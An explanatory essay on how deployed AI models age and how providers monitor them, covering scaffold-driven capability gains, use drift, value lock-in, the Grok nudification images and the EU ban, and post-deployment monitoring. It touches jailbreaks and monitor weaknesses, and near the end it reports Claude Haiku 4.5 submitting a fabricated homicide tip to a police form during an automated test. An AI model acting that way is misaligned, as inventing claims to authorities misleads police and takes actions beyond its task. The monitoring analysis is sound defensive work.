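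A test of a dangerous ability at release is therefore closer to a minimum than a maximum estimate of what the model can do. Suppose a developer requires stronger protections for any model that completes at least half of a set of hacking tasks. A model that scores 45% at release would need no extra protections, but a 10-point gain from a new scaffold would take it past the threshold. The developer could allow for this by setting a lower threshold or by repeating the test whenever scaffolds improve. Defenders can also use better scaffolds, so a gain in ability doesn't necessarily increase harm.

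Tools also affect how much damage a mistake can do. If a model can only suggest a bad command in text, a person may notice the mistake before running it, but a model with access to the server can run the command itself. Claude Haiku 4.5 could submit a false tip to a police website in July 2026 only because it had access to the live internet.

### New users and purposes

People can also change what they use a model for while its weights and tools stay the same. This is one kind of *drift*, a change since release in a model's inputs, uses or measured results. AISI found that more than a third of people in the UK have used AI for emotional support or social interaction, and that people increasingly entrust agents with important tasks such as transferring assets. These findings cover AI systems in general, so they don't show how the use of any one model has changed.

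A change in the mix of uses can raise the overall failure rate even if the model performs exactly as before on every kind of request. If sᵢ is the share of conversations of type i and pᵢ is the failure rate for that type, the overall rate is

p = Σ sᵢpᵢ

Suppose a chatbot gives a harmful answer in 0.01% of general conversations and 1% of conversations about medicine doses. If 1% of its conversations are about doses, it gives about 200 harmful answers per million conversations. If that share grows to 20%, the number rises to about 2,080. Testing each type of conversation separately would still give the same results as at release.

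The same answer can also do more harm in a new setting. A medical student may check a wrong dose against a textbook, but a patient without a doctor may take it. When a model is used as a companion, harm may build up over months, as some users' attachment to GPT-4o suggests, and a test of single replies would not detect it. If an agent has access to a bank account, a misunderstanding can lead to a payment the user did not intend.

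The risk from a model also depends partly on its users' skills. In one study, AISI asked people without a scientific background to write laboratory instructions for recovering a virus. Those with access to leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing feasible instructions compared with those who had only the internet. A trained virologist would presumably have gained much less from the same models.

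Changes in use may be slow enough for a provider to notice. When OpenAI tried to forecast misbehaviour before release, changes in what users asked explained only a small part of the largest error. But that study compared real conversations from before and after a launch. A model's users could change much faster if a company put an old general model inside a new product, such as a companion app for teenagers.

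### Telling the causes apart

When a model causes harm, investigators can often find the reason by replaying the conversation and changing one thing at a time. To do so, they need the exact model snapshot, the full input including any hidden instructions, the date, and a record of what the tools did.

| Possible cause | Test | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated knowledge | Add the current facts to the input | The harmful answer goes away |
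| New tools or scaffold | Restore the software used at release | The model can no longer do the harm |
| New use | Compare the request with the uses tested at release | The model behaves as it did at release, but the purpose or the user is new |
| New jailbreak | Remove the part of the input that defeats the safeguards | The model refuses |
| New weights | Run the earlier snapshot | The earlier snapshot behaves safely |

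Adding the missing facts to a model's input can test for outdated knowledge, but it would also correct an error that the model had on release day. Investigators should therefore check when the facts became public. If that was before the model's training cutoff, as with most of the flaws in the study by Wang and colleagues, the advice was already bad at release. Investigators should also check whether a search had already put the right facts in the input, in which case the model had the information and failed to use it.

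A change of use is the hardest of these causes to establish, because replaying the conversation usually produces the same answer on the old and new systems. The evidence has to come from outside the conversation, such as who the user was, what they did with the answer, and whether the provider had tested or advertised the model for that purpose.

Models can give different answers to the same input. If investigators change something and replay an input that led to a harmful answer, that answer may be missing by chance, and they might wrongly credit the change. They need to run each version many times and compare how often the harmful answer appears.

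An incident can also have several causes. In the PHP example, suppose the shop owner had let the model control the server, and it installed a vulnerable version without asking. Adding the advisory to the input might have led it to install a fixed version. Without control of the server, the model would have given the same bad advice, but the owner could have checked it before acting on it. Outdated knowledge and new tools would both have contributed to the break-in, and correcting either could have prevented it.

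## Changing social norms and laws

In the PHP example, the harm grew while the limit on acceptable harm stayed the same. The limit, L in the rule N × p × D ≤ L, can also fall when people come to reject something a model has been doing since its release, or when a legislature forbids it. Developers also build the norms of its time into each model, partly on purpose and partly by accident, and those norms stay in the weights when public opinion changes.

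### How norms get into a model

A language model learns much of what counts as normal from its training text. If thousands of writers call somebody "an alcoholic", the model will tend to use the word too, even if its developer disapproves.

Developers then train the model on people's judgements. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked the model's attempts. OpenAI trained a second model, the reward model, to predict the rankings, then trained InstructGPT to write answers that the reward model scored highly. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

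This kind of training can turn a narrow majority into near-unanimity. The usual formula links the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B with the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If 60% of raters prefer A, the difference in scores is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Developers usually also penalise the model for moving far from its earlier behaviour, and β is the strength of that penalty. If the model used to give A and B equally often, ideal training would change the odds of A over B to

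e^((r(A) − r(B))/β)

With β = 0.1, a common choice in research, the odds in favor of A are about 58 to 1, so the model gives the majority's answer 98% of the time even though the raters split 60 to 40. If opinion later reverses, a newly trained model would give B 98% of the time, while the old one would keep giving A. Real training doesn't fully reach this ideal, so the figures exaggerate the effect.

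A written policy is easier to inspect than a set of rankings. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) had a model criticise and rewrite its own answers according to a list of principles, then trained it on the results. A company can revise such a list at any time, but a model trained on the old list will not change until someone retrains it. System prompts and filters are outside the weights, so a provider can change them the same day.

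### The value lock-in argument

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) warns that language models could hold back social change, a risk it calls "value-lock". Philosophers usually use the similar term "value lock-in" for a future in which one set of values stays in power indefinitely. The paper's claim is narrower and has four premises.

Social movements help change norms by deliberately introducing new words and new ways of describing events. As Black Lives Matter grew, for example, Wikipedia's editors covered shootings of Black people more fully and more quickly, and wrote or revised articles about earlier cases.

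The second premise is that a model learns from text collected up to a certain date, so it misses later revisions. The text also represents some groups and movements more than others. GPT-2 was trained on web pages linked from Reddit, and Bender and colleagues cite a survey in which 67% of American Reddit users were men and 64% were aged 18 to 29. Movements that the press ignores may leave hardly any text to learn from.

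Third, they argue that even big companies are unlikely to retrain a large model often enough to keep up, because retraining costs so much. Finally, people build other products on the model, and these repeat the older view to their users.

The premise about cost is now the most outdated. Leading companies release new models several times a year, although a new release isn't always trained on newer text (Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2 have the same knowledge cutoff). Many changes also don't need full retraining. In *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, Solaiman and Dennison (2021) wrote only 80 short texts that expressed a chosen set of values. Training GPT-3 a little further on these texts moved its answers towards those values, and the effect was stronger in larger versions of the model.

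Bender and colleagues considered this kind of further training, but argued that someone would still have to choose suitable data and check that the model had adopted the new view. This is still true now that training is cheaper. Someone also has to notice that a norm has changed and decide that the model should follow it. A model's values can therefore stay out of date because its provider neglects to update them or prefers them as they are, even if changing them would be easy.

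Some evidence supports the premise about repetition. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) studied the idea that models learn people's beliefs, repeat them to users, and then learn from text those users have influenced. In records of real conversations, they found sudden and lasting drops in diversity after new versions of GPT came out. A feedback loop could explain these drops, but so could changes at those times in who used the model or why.

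### Dated language in current models

Medical language provides a fairly clear test of whether a model's wording is outdated, because professional bodies publish lists of terms they want people to stop using. In *Stigmatizing Language in Large Language Models for Alcohol and Substance Use Disorders*, Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2025) asked 14 models 60 questions about addiction. Stigmatising language appeared in 35.4% of the answers when the models had no instructions to avoid it, and in 6.3% when they did.

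The models had evidently learned the preferred terms but didn't use them by default. Many people still use the older words in ordinary speech, so the result may reflect a disagreement between doctors and the public as much as the age of the training text.

A model's whole way of writing is harder to change than the particular words it uses. In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) tried to get current models to write like people of an earlier period. Showing the models examples of period prose did not produce a consistent period style. Further training produced text that fooled an automated judge, but human readers could still tell the difference. Because the models were imitating older writing, the experiment is only indirect evidence about how an old model would adapt to new norms, but it suggests that instructions may remove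 a model's outdated words without removing the assumptions behind them.

Neither study followed one model as it aged. Researchers could do so by putting the same survey questions to a fixed snapshot every year and comparing its answers with that year's public opinion. Suppose 55% of people accept a practice when a developer trains a model, and 70% accept it five years later. A model that matched public opinion at first would then be 15 points below it.

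### Dated classifiers and benchmarks

Toxicity classifiers, the models that score how offensive a text is, also reflect the judgements of a particular time, because developers train them on examples that people have labelled. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) found that classifiers trained on popular datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if its author was African American. A developer who used such a classifier to clean training text or filter replies would pass the labellers' norms on to another model.

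Many researchers have used Perspective API, a toxicity classifier hosted by Google's Jigsaw unit. Jigsaw retrains it from time to time, so the same sentence can get a different score a year later. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) used a newer version of the classifier to rescore the stored outputs of the models in HELM, a well-known benchmark. The ranking of the models changed even though their outputs were the same.

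A published claim that a new model is less toxic than an old one may therefore be wrong if the two scores came from different versions of the classifier. Researchers can avoid this by keeping the old model's outputs and rescoring both sets with one version. They can use an old version to check whether a model's behaviour has changed since 2021, but they need a current one to help judge whether that behaviour is acceptable now.

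### Whose norms should count

People rarely all change their views at once, so a provider updating a model has to decide whose views to follow. Leaving that choice to raters and staff favours some groups' views over others. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus et al., 2023) compared models' answers to American opinion polls with those of 60 demographic groups. The gap between the models and most groups was about as large as the gap between Democrats and Republicans on climate change. Training on human feedback had moved OpenAI's models towards the views of liberal, well-educated and wealthier people.

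One proposal is to ask the public how models should behave. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024), about 1,000 Americans proposed and voted on principles for a chatbot, and Anthropic trained a model on the result. The model was about as capable as one trained on the company's own principles and showed less bias on nine social dimensions. OpenAI (2025) used public input more cautiously in *Collective alignment*. It asked more than 1,000 people around the world how its models should behave, found that they largely agreed with its existing policy, and changed the policy on some of the points where they disagreed.

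The main argument for following public opinion is legitimacy, because a few unelected companies now influence how hundreds of millions of people write and look for advice. Surveys also help providers notice when a norm has changed, something the value lock-in argument suggests they do poorly.

But a majority can be wrong or intolerant, and a model that followed it could treat minorities badly. Opinion also differs between countries, so a global product can't follow every public. Both opinion and government policy can also reverse. In July 2025, an American executive order told federal agencies to buy only language models that met its standards of "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality", and it named diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology to keep out. A later government could order the opposite. If providers retrained their models after every such change, businesses that depend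 on steady behaviour would suffer, and whoever held power could influence what the models' users read.

Pluralists want models to take fewer sides. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore et al., 2024) describes models that present the range of reasonable views, adopt a particular viewpoint when a user asks, or give answers in the same proportions as a population. This approach works well for a question such as whether to eat meat, though someone still has to decide which views are reasonable. It works badly when a model must either comply or refuse, as with a request to generate a picture.

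Much of the disagreement comes from treating all norms alike. For contested opinions, the case for pluralism is strong, and a provider has little reason to adjust a model every time polls shift. But pluralism does not protect people who are harmed by a model's output without having agreed to take part, such as those depicted in sexual images made without their consent. In these cases, a law passed after public debate is a better basis for deciding what is acceptable than a survey or the judgment of a company's policy team.

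### From Grok to a European ban

In late December 2025 and January 2026, users of the social network X replied to photographs of women by asking Grok, xAI's chatbot, to undress the women or put them in bikinis. Grok often complied and posted the results publicly. Euronews (2026) puts the number of non-consensual sexually explicit images of women and children in the millions. In mid-January, X said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes. The company could do this with a filter, without changing the model's weights.

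Few people had thought such images acceptable before January, so the argument was mostly about who should answer for them. *Sexualized images on X*, by AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group that studies automated systems, reports that X blamed users for their prompts. Many lawmakers came to think that the company offering the tool was also responsible, and the law began to set a limit for the system that produced the images.

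The EU added a ban on "nudification" tools, which turn an ordinary photograph of a person into a nude one, to a bill already under way. The European Commission had proposed the bill in November 2025, chiefly to delay and simplify parts of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. Parliament and the member states added the ban and reached agreement on 7 May 2026. The European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026) presented the ban and the delays as one package. Parliament approved the text by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* press release. The resulting law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), entered into force on 27 July, and the ban applied from 2 December.

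About eleven months passed between the outcry and the ban, which is fast for European legislation but slow compared with how quickly an image tool spreads. X had changed Grok within weeks.

### What the ban covers

The ban applies to AI systems that generate or alter realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. A second clause covers child sexual abuse material, regardless of consent. Police work and safety testing can be exempt from this clause where national law allows it.

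"Intimate parts" means the genitals, pubic area, anus, exposed buttocks, and exposed female breasts. The ban excludes cartoons and realistic pictures of partly dressed people whose intimate parts are covered. This is a large gap, because many of the Grok images from January showed women in bikinis, and a provider could probably still offer a tool that makes such images without breaking this rule. Shortly before Parliament's vote, AI images of Italy's prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, in lingerie brought the subject back into the news, according to Tech Policy Press' *EU lawmakers move to ban AI nudifiers but enforcement remains unclear*. Those images may well fall outside the ban too.

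For a provider, everything depends on a test in the new Article 5(1a), which EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, gives in full. The provider breaks the law if making such material is the system's intended purpose. It also breaks the law if both of the following are true:

- The system's design or abilities make such material a foreseeable and repeatable result, without significant technical modification.
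- The system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to reliably prevent the material and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

The regulation's introductory notes, called recitals, list possible safeguards, including cleaning the training data, refusal training, filters, and ways for people to report abuse. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently less likely. The notes do not specify a permitted failure rate.

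Applied to some invented systems, the test gives roughly these results.

| System | Result for the provider | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An app sold for undressing people in photographs without their consent | Banned | This is its purpose |
| A general image generator that makes such pictures on request and has no filters | Banned | The result is foreseeable and nothing prevents it |
| The same generator with up-to-date filters, whose provider blocks new ways round them | Allowed | The safeguards are adequate |
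| The same generator three years later, with the same filters | Probably banned | The safeguards have fallen behind the state of the art |
| A photo editor that brightens an existing nude picture | Allowed | It doesn't expose anything more |

The image generator's weights are the same in all three of its rows. Because the standard follows the state of the art, better filters at other companies can make an old system unlawful. A newly published jailbreak can also do this if the provider hears that people are using it and does nothing. A provider therefore has to monitor its model in use to be sure of staying within the law.

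Deployers, the AI Act's term for those who use a system professionally, break the ban only if they use the system for the purpose of making the forbidden material. The Act's definition excludes personal use, so a private person who makes a fake nude from a classmate's photograph is not a deployer, but may be committing a crime under national law.

Open-weight models are the hardest case because the publisher has no control over a copy from which someone has removed the safeguards. While lawmakers were still negotiating, Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann of AlgorithmWatch argued in *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026) that whoever removed the safeguards should be liable. The final text partly follows this approach. The publisher is not liable for results that require "significant technical modification", and its duty to correct misuse depends on what is reasonable for the way it released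 the system, such as an open-source release. But the regulation doesn't define a significant modification. Retraining a model on thousands of pornographic images would presumably qualify, while deleting one line of code that calls a filter might not. If deleting that line doesn't qualify, a publisher whose only safeguard is a removable filter could be breaking the law.

### Fines and early enforcement

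The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €700 million. Jarovsky, a specialist in AI law, explains in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026) that the maximum for small and medium-sized companies is the lower of the two figures. An undressing site with a turnover of €5 million would therefore risk at most €350,000. The largest fines threaten companies like X, but a small business built entirely on the forbidden images might treat its fine as a business expense unless the authorities also take its service off the market.

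According to *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026), national authorities are the main enforcers of the ban. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises most systems whose maker also developed the underlying model, and any system built into a very large online platform. Grok on X appears to qualify on both grounds. The AI Office can inspect premises, demand access to a system, and impose daily penalties on companies that don't comply with its decisions. If a national authority asks the AI Office to look into a company, the office has up to four months to say whether it will act.

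On the afternoon the EU's ban took effect, nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still online there, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). Green members of the European Parliament who want tougher enforcement commissioned the research from the German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation. The ten sites drew more than 38 million visits worldwide in October, including over 6 million from the EU. The only site that seemed to have gone offline was governed by Estonian law. A check on the first day mostly measures how many sites closed voluntarily, so it can't show whether enforcement will work. Sites with a legal home inside the EU may be easier to deal with, but the Estonian site is only one case.

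The Commission also targeted the services through which people find these tools. In *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*, it announced requests for information to Google Play, the Apple App Store, Google Search and Meta under a separate law, the Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms. The Commission says app stores are often the main way people get the apps.

Websites are less dependent on such companies. *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026), from ISD, a research group that studies online harm, counted 181 nudification websites that together had over 40 million unique visitors a month. For the ten largest, 52.4% of visits came from people typing the address or using a bookmark, and 25% came from search results. If search engines removed these ten sites from their results, about three-quarters of the visits would not be affected immediately, although the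 sites might find fewer new customers.

Earlier action against sexual deepfakes gives little reason for optimism. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, a study from February 2026, tracked weekly posts, new contributors and requests on three websites after a legal signal and the removal of a platform happened close together. It compared sharing with an estimate, based on earlier data, of what would have happened otherwise, and found no sustained fall on any of the sites. The European ban could have a different effect because it covers the tools that make the images, not the sharing of them, but people who already have an open-weight image model such as Stable Diffusion 1.5 can make the images without a website.

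Companies also don't yet have final guidance on the test. The Commission's draft guidelines are open for comment until 8 January 2027, more than a month after the ban began to apply.

### Rules for systems already in use

A second duty, under Article 50(2) of the AI Act, requires providers to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a form that software can detect. Systems launched on or after 2 August 2026 had to comply from the start, while those already on the market had until 2 December. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026).

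The marking duty applies to AI systems and not to models, according to *EU finalises transparency rules for AI generated content* by the law firm Paul, Weiss. A company that builds an app on someone else's model must therefore ensure that the app's output is marked. It can often do this without changing the model's weights, for example by adding a label to an image file and hiding a faint pattern in the pixels. For text, a provider can adjust the sampling step so that the choice of words forms a statistical pattern. The marking only has to be as reliable as is technically feasible, and tools that only help with standard editing are exempt.

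Providers of general-purpose models, which people can use for many different tasks, have duties such as documenting how they trained the model. Providers of models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Modified GPAI Models, EU AI Act*, while providers of newer models have had to comply from the start. The 2026 regulation amended the paragraphs before and after this rule but did not change the rule itself. Many of the older models will probably be out of service by August 2027, in which case their providers will never have to bring them up to standard.

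These grace periods each have an end date. If a high-risk system, such as software that screens job applicants, is on the market before the high-risk requirements start to apply, its provider has to meet them only after making significant changes to the design. The recitals also call this a "grace period", but it has no end date for most private companies.

| Rule | Older systems or models | When they must comply |
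|---|---|---|
| Ban on non-consensual sexual images | All, whatever their age | 2 December 2026 |
| Marking of AI output | Systems on the market before 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| General-purpose model duties | Models released before 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2027 |
| High-risk requirements, public authorities | Systems intended for their use | 2 August 2030 |
| High-risk requirements, other users | Systems on the market before 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 if part of a regulated product | Only after a significant design change |

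Suppose a company starts selling a tool for screening job applicants in November 2027. In 2035 it can still sell new copies of the same design without meeting the high-risk requirements, while a rival that enters the market in January 2028 has to meet them all. The Act's outright bans still apply to the older tool. But the exemption gives the company a reason not to improve it, because replacing an outdated model with a safer one could count as a significant change and make the full requirements apply.

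## Monitoring a model in use

*Post-deployment monitoring* means measuring a system after people have started to use it. A provider has to do this by watching how people use the model, testing it again, listening to outsiders who find faults, and keeping up with the law. Inspecting the model's weights will not reveal that it has aged, because the weights have not changed.

### Six things to monitor

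Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) studied what organisations monitor and what gets in their way. They reviewed 87 papers and ran three workshops in April and May 2025 with staff from more than ten US federal agencies and about 200 outside experts. Their report, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as AI 800-4, sorts monitoring into six categories. The questions in the table below follow the report, and the last column adds the kind of ageing that each category could reveal.

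| Category | Question | Ageing it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Outdated knowledge, effects of new tools |
| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Changes in the software around the model |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and are its outputs good? | New users and purposes |
| Security | Where is it open to attack and misuse? | New jailbreaks |
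| Compliance | Does it follow the relevant laws and rules? | New laws |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it help people flourish? | Harm spread thinly over many users, changing norms |

Compliance and operational monitoring received less attention than other kinds of monitoring in both the workshops and the papers. The papers focused more on security, and the workshops more on human factors. If practice follows the literature, providers are better prepared for new jailbreaks than for new laws, but this inference is fairly weak because the proportions depend on who attended the workshops and which papers Rao and colleagues found. They collected views about monitoring and did not measure how well it works.

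### Logs and summaries

Most monitoring starts with usage logs, which record what people asked, what the model replied and what it did with its tools. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes three layers of automated checks. Fast classifiers screen requests and replies as they happen. Slower, more expensive classifiers re-examine whatever the fast ones flagged. Other monitors periodically search stored logs for failures that the fast checks can't detect.

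A second check can reduce the number of transcripts staff have to read. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 out of a million conversations in a day involve serious misuse. A fast classifier that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest will raise 9 real alerts and about 1,000 false ones. If the slower classifier keeps 90% of the real alerts and 2% of the false ones, staff have about 28 transcripts to read, about 8 of which involve serious misuse. The second check removes fewer false alerts if both classifiers tend to make the same mistakes.

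Logs are good at revealing new uses, such as a rise in questions about medicine doses. They also show people trying known attacks. They are much worse at revealing outdated knowledge, because an answer recommending a withdrawn drug looks like any other.

A provider can search old logs for past problems once it knows what to look for. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* reports that one such search found four models that had reached the open internet.

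Providers can reduce how much private text their staff read by working from summaries. Anthropic's Clio, for example, reports patterns across many conversations. Rao and colleagues note that its developers acknowledge a trade-off between privacy and detail, and say that Clio can't establish for certain what a user intended. A summary of a very small group can reveal who is in it, so a tool designed to protect privacy leaves small groups out. If a tool reported only topics with at least 1,000 conversations, a jailbreak that 40 people were sharing would not appear.

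### Reports from outside

Automated monitors miss many incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. The study covered operational incidents, so the share could be quite different for harmful answers.

A flaw report describes a weakness in a model, whether or not it has harmed anyone. These reports are probably the best source of information about jailbreaks, because outsiders do much of the searching for them. But one attendee at the NIST workshops did not know where to report a problem with a model's behaviour rather than an ordinary security hole, and the papers describe the lack of a central body to receive such reports.

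Incident reports describe harm, or sometimes near misses. They can reveal any kind of ageing, including outdated advice that looked normal in the logs, but usually only after the harm has happened. Attendees also complained that incident monitoring depends heavily on what the news covers. Asking users directly can also give a skewed picture, because unhappy people are the most likely to answer a pop-up survey.

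A rising number of incident reports doesn't necessarily mean that a model is getting worse. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) separate three things that raw counts mix together:

recorded incidents = exposure × harm per exposure × share reported

Reports of harm can increase even as each conversation becomes safer, because they also depend on exposure (the opportunity for harm, such as the number of conversations on a topic) and on the share of harms that people report. If exposure doubles, harm per conversation falls by a quarter, and press attention triples the share reported, the number of reports rises to 4.5 times its old level (2 × 0.75 × 3).

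Mengesha and colleagues tried their method on chatbots that encourage, or fail to discourage, suicide or self-harm. They found 2 matching entries in the AI Incident Database for 2024 and 12 for 2025. But some of the 2025 entries covered many cases, and the estimated number of harmful conversations rose from 2 to between 10,014 and 110,025. The increase is sixfold if one counts entries and at least five-thousandfold if one counts estimated conversations, and neither figure allows for growth in the use of chatbots. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) use incident stories only to classify causes and decline to calculate rates from them.

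To keep up with changes in law, a provider needs someone to read the law. Usage logs would not have shown that the EU was about to ban nudification tools. Attendees at the NIST workshops found policy complex and hard to follow, and a global provider has to follow it in many countries at once. Norms that have not yet become law are even harder to track, and the evidence about them is mostly complaints, surveys and press coverage.

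### Repeating the release test

A provider can also run its release test again. Suppose a model failed 10 out of 2,000 prompts at release and fails 20 out of 2,000 a year later, so that its failure rate has doubled from 0.5% to 1%. To judge whether chance could explain the difference, a statistician divides it by its standard error:

z = (p₂ − p₁) / √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of prompts, and p is the failure rate in both tests combined, 0.75%. This gives a z of about 1.8. By convention, a difference is significant if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96, which happens by chance 5% of the time when nothing has changed. The doubling falls just short of 1.96, so a provider following the convention would record no significant change. With 8,000 prompts in each test, the same two rates give a z of about 3.7, which is very unlikely to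 arise by chance if nothing has changed.

If the true failure rate had doubled from 0.5% to 1%, two tests of 2,000 prompts each would miss the change about 55% of the time. Two tests of 8,000 prompts each would miss it about 4% of the time.

The formula treats the two sets of prompts as separate random samples. If the provider uses the same 2,000 prompts both times, it can learn more by comparing the results prompt by prompt. Suppose the 10 prompts that failed before still fail, and 10 others now fail too. If changes in either direction were equally likely, all 10 changes would be in the same direction only about once in 500 times. If the 10 old failures have all disappeared and 20 different prompts now fail, the evidence is no stronger than when the samples are treated as separate.

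Frequent testing makes a false alarm more likely. A provider that ran 52 independent weekly tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, would have a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Pan and colleagues recommend sequential methods, which treat the results as one continuing series and set the alarm threshold for the series as a whole.

Repeating a fixed test is useful for catching changes in the system. A frozen model that gets the same prompts under the same settings will give the same answers, apart from random variation, so a change in its score probably means that something in the system has changed, such as a filter, a tool or (without the tester's knowledge) the weights. But the test misses any jailbreak that isn't among its prompts, and it misses new norms because the scoring still reflects the old ones. An answer key from release day would also mark a drug that has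 since been withdrawn as correct. These gaps are the main weakness of repeated tests, and using eight million old prompts instead of 2,000 would not fix them.

A provider therefore needs a second set of prompts that it keeps up to date with current attacks, facts and rules. A worse score on that set could just mean that the new prompts are harder. The provider can check this by also running them on the release configuration, if it has kept a copy.

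### A setting that changes every day

Keeping the settings the same is difficult because the date in a model's hidden preamble changes every day. The earlier finding that a different date makes 15 to 32% of successful jailbreaks fail comes from 786 prompts that had all worked on Llama-3.2-3B with the date 26 April 2026. When Zahran and colleagues reran them with that date, all 786 worked and every reply was identical, so the date alone caused the failures on other dates. More than half of the prompts failed on at least one of eight other dates between 2024 and 2026, but only 2.5% failed on all eight.

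A provider that saves successful jailbreaks and tries them again months later could therefore see the success rate drop by a quarter without having fixed anything. The error tends to make the model look as if it has become safer, because the collection includes only prompts that worked on one particular day and leaves out those that failed that day but would work on another.

No date in that period significantly changed how often any of the six models refused harmless requests. But some dates weakened a set of detectors that use the internal activity of Llama-3.2-3B to identify harmful prompts. The share of harmful prompts they missed rose from 2.4% to between 3.7% and 4.4%. A monitor can therefore miss more harmful prompts even when its settings stay the same.

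Zahran and colleagues checked eleven widely used evaluation packages and found that none fixes the date by default. They recommend fixing it and reporting it with the results. That is clearly right for comparing two tests, but users of a live service get today's date, so a provider that wants to know how its model behaves now should also test with today's date. None of the models they tested had more than 24 billion parameters, so the effect on the largest hosted models may differ.

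### Drift, visibility and pace

It is easier to notice that users' questions have changed than to find out whether the answers have become worse. Checking the answers requires someone to establish the correct ones, and the papers that Rao and colleagues reviewed describe such labels as late, costly or unavailable. If questions about medicine doses grow from 1% to 20% of a chatbot's conversations, the provider can see this drift in its logs, but it may never learn which patients took a wrong dose. Attendees also asked whether anyone had recorded a baseline for comparison, and how large a deviation should trigger a review. Some effects appear only through long-term tracking, and few organisations are set up to do it.

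Another barrier is that a developer whose model runs inside another company's app often doesn't know what people use it for unless that company monitors use and shares the results. Activity logs may contain personal data that the company can't legally pass on without consent, and promises to business customers can also prevent sharing. Employers have a similar difficulty when their staff use AI through personal accounts. The publisher of an open-weight model sees the least, because downloaded copies don't send it logs.

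The third barrier was the pace of change. Attendees struggled to check new features from vendors before their organisations started using them. Human reviewers can't keep up with a fast-growing service. Standards written today are also unlikely to be sufficient in a year, according to one of the papers.

Visibility looks the hardest of these to improve, because a developer can pay for more labels and reviewers, but spending more doesn't give it the right to see another company's records.

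### From signal to decision

Once a signal arrives, someone has to triage it, which means checking whether the problem is real, judging how serious it is and sending it to the right people. Suppose a pharmacist reports that a hosted model recommended a drug that a regulator withdrew last month. The provider can repeat the request on the same snapshot, with the same hidden instructions and date, to confirm the fault. It can then search its logs for similar conversations. If 300 people received the advice and the drug damages the heart, the case should go straight to someone with the authority to restrict the service. A report that the model recommended a website that no longer exists could wait for a weekly review.

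The industry has no standard classification for AI incidents, as Sidhu and colleagues point out, so two companies might rank the same report differently. One attendee at the NIST workshops said it was unclear what the plan was after someone detected an anomaly. Agreeing on thresholds in advance would help, because an employee who has to argue for restricting a popular product during an incident is in a weak position.

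Investigators also need to know what the system was allowed to do and who approved it. Sidhu and colleagues recommend keeping records of changes in permissions, safeguards and design decisions along with the technical logs.

Slow decisions allow more harm. In the invented example from the start, a new attack raised the harm from a model to 20 cases a day. If the provider stops the attack after two days, there will have been 40 cases, compared with about 1,200 if it takes two months.

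Older high-risk industries also record near misses, which reveal dangerous conditions before anyone gets hurt. Near misses happen fairly often with AI too, including one in Philadelphia, but there is no widely used system for recording them.

### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 18 July 2026, in an automated test, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 visit randomly selected web pages, make up example tasks and carry them out. One page about an unsolved murder had a police tip form. The model filled it in and wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" in the area. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's acknowledgement that the website contained no description of the killer.

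The tip did little damage. Police later found it marked as spam in the website's records and confirmed that it had never reached investigators (Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026). They did not know about it until Anthropic told them on 7 October (CBS News, *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*, 2026), 81 days after it was submitted. The police called the delay of more than two months in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

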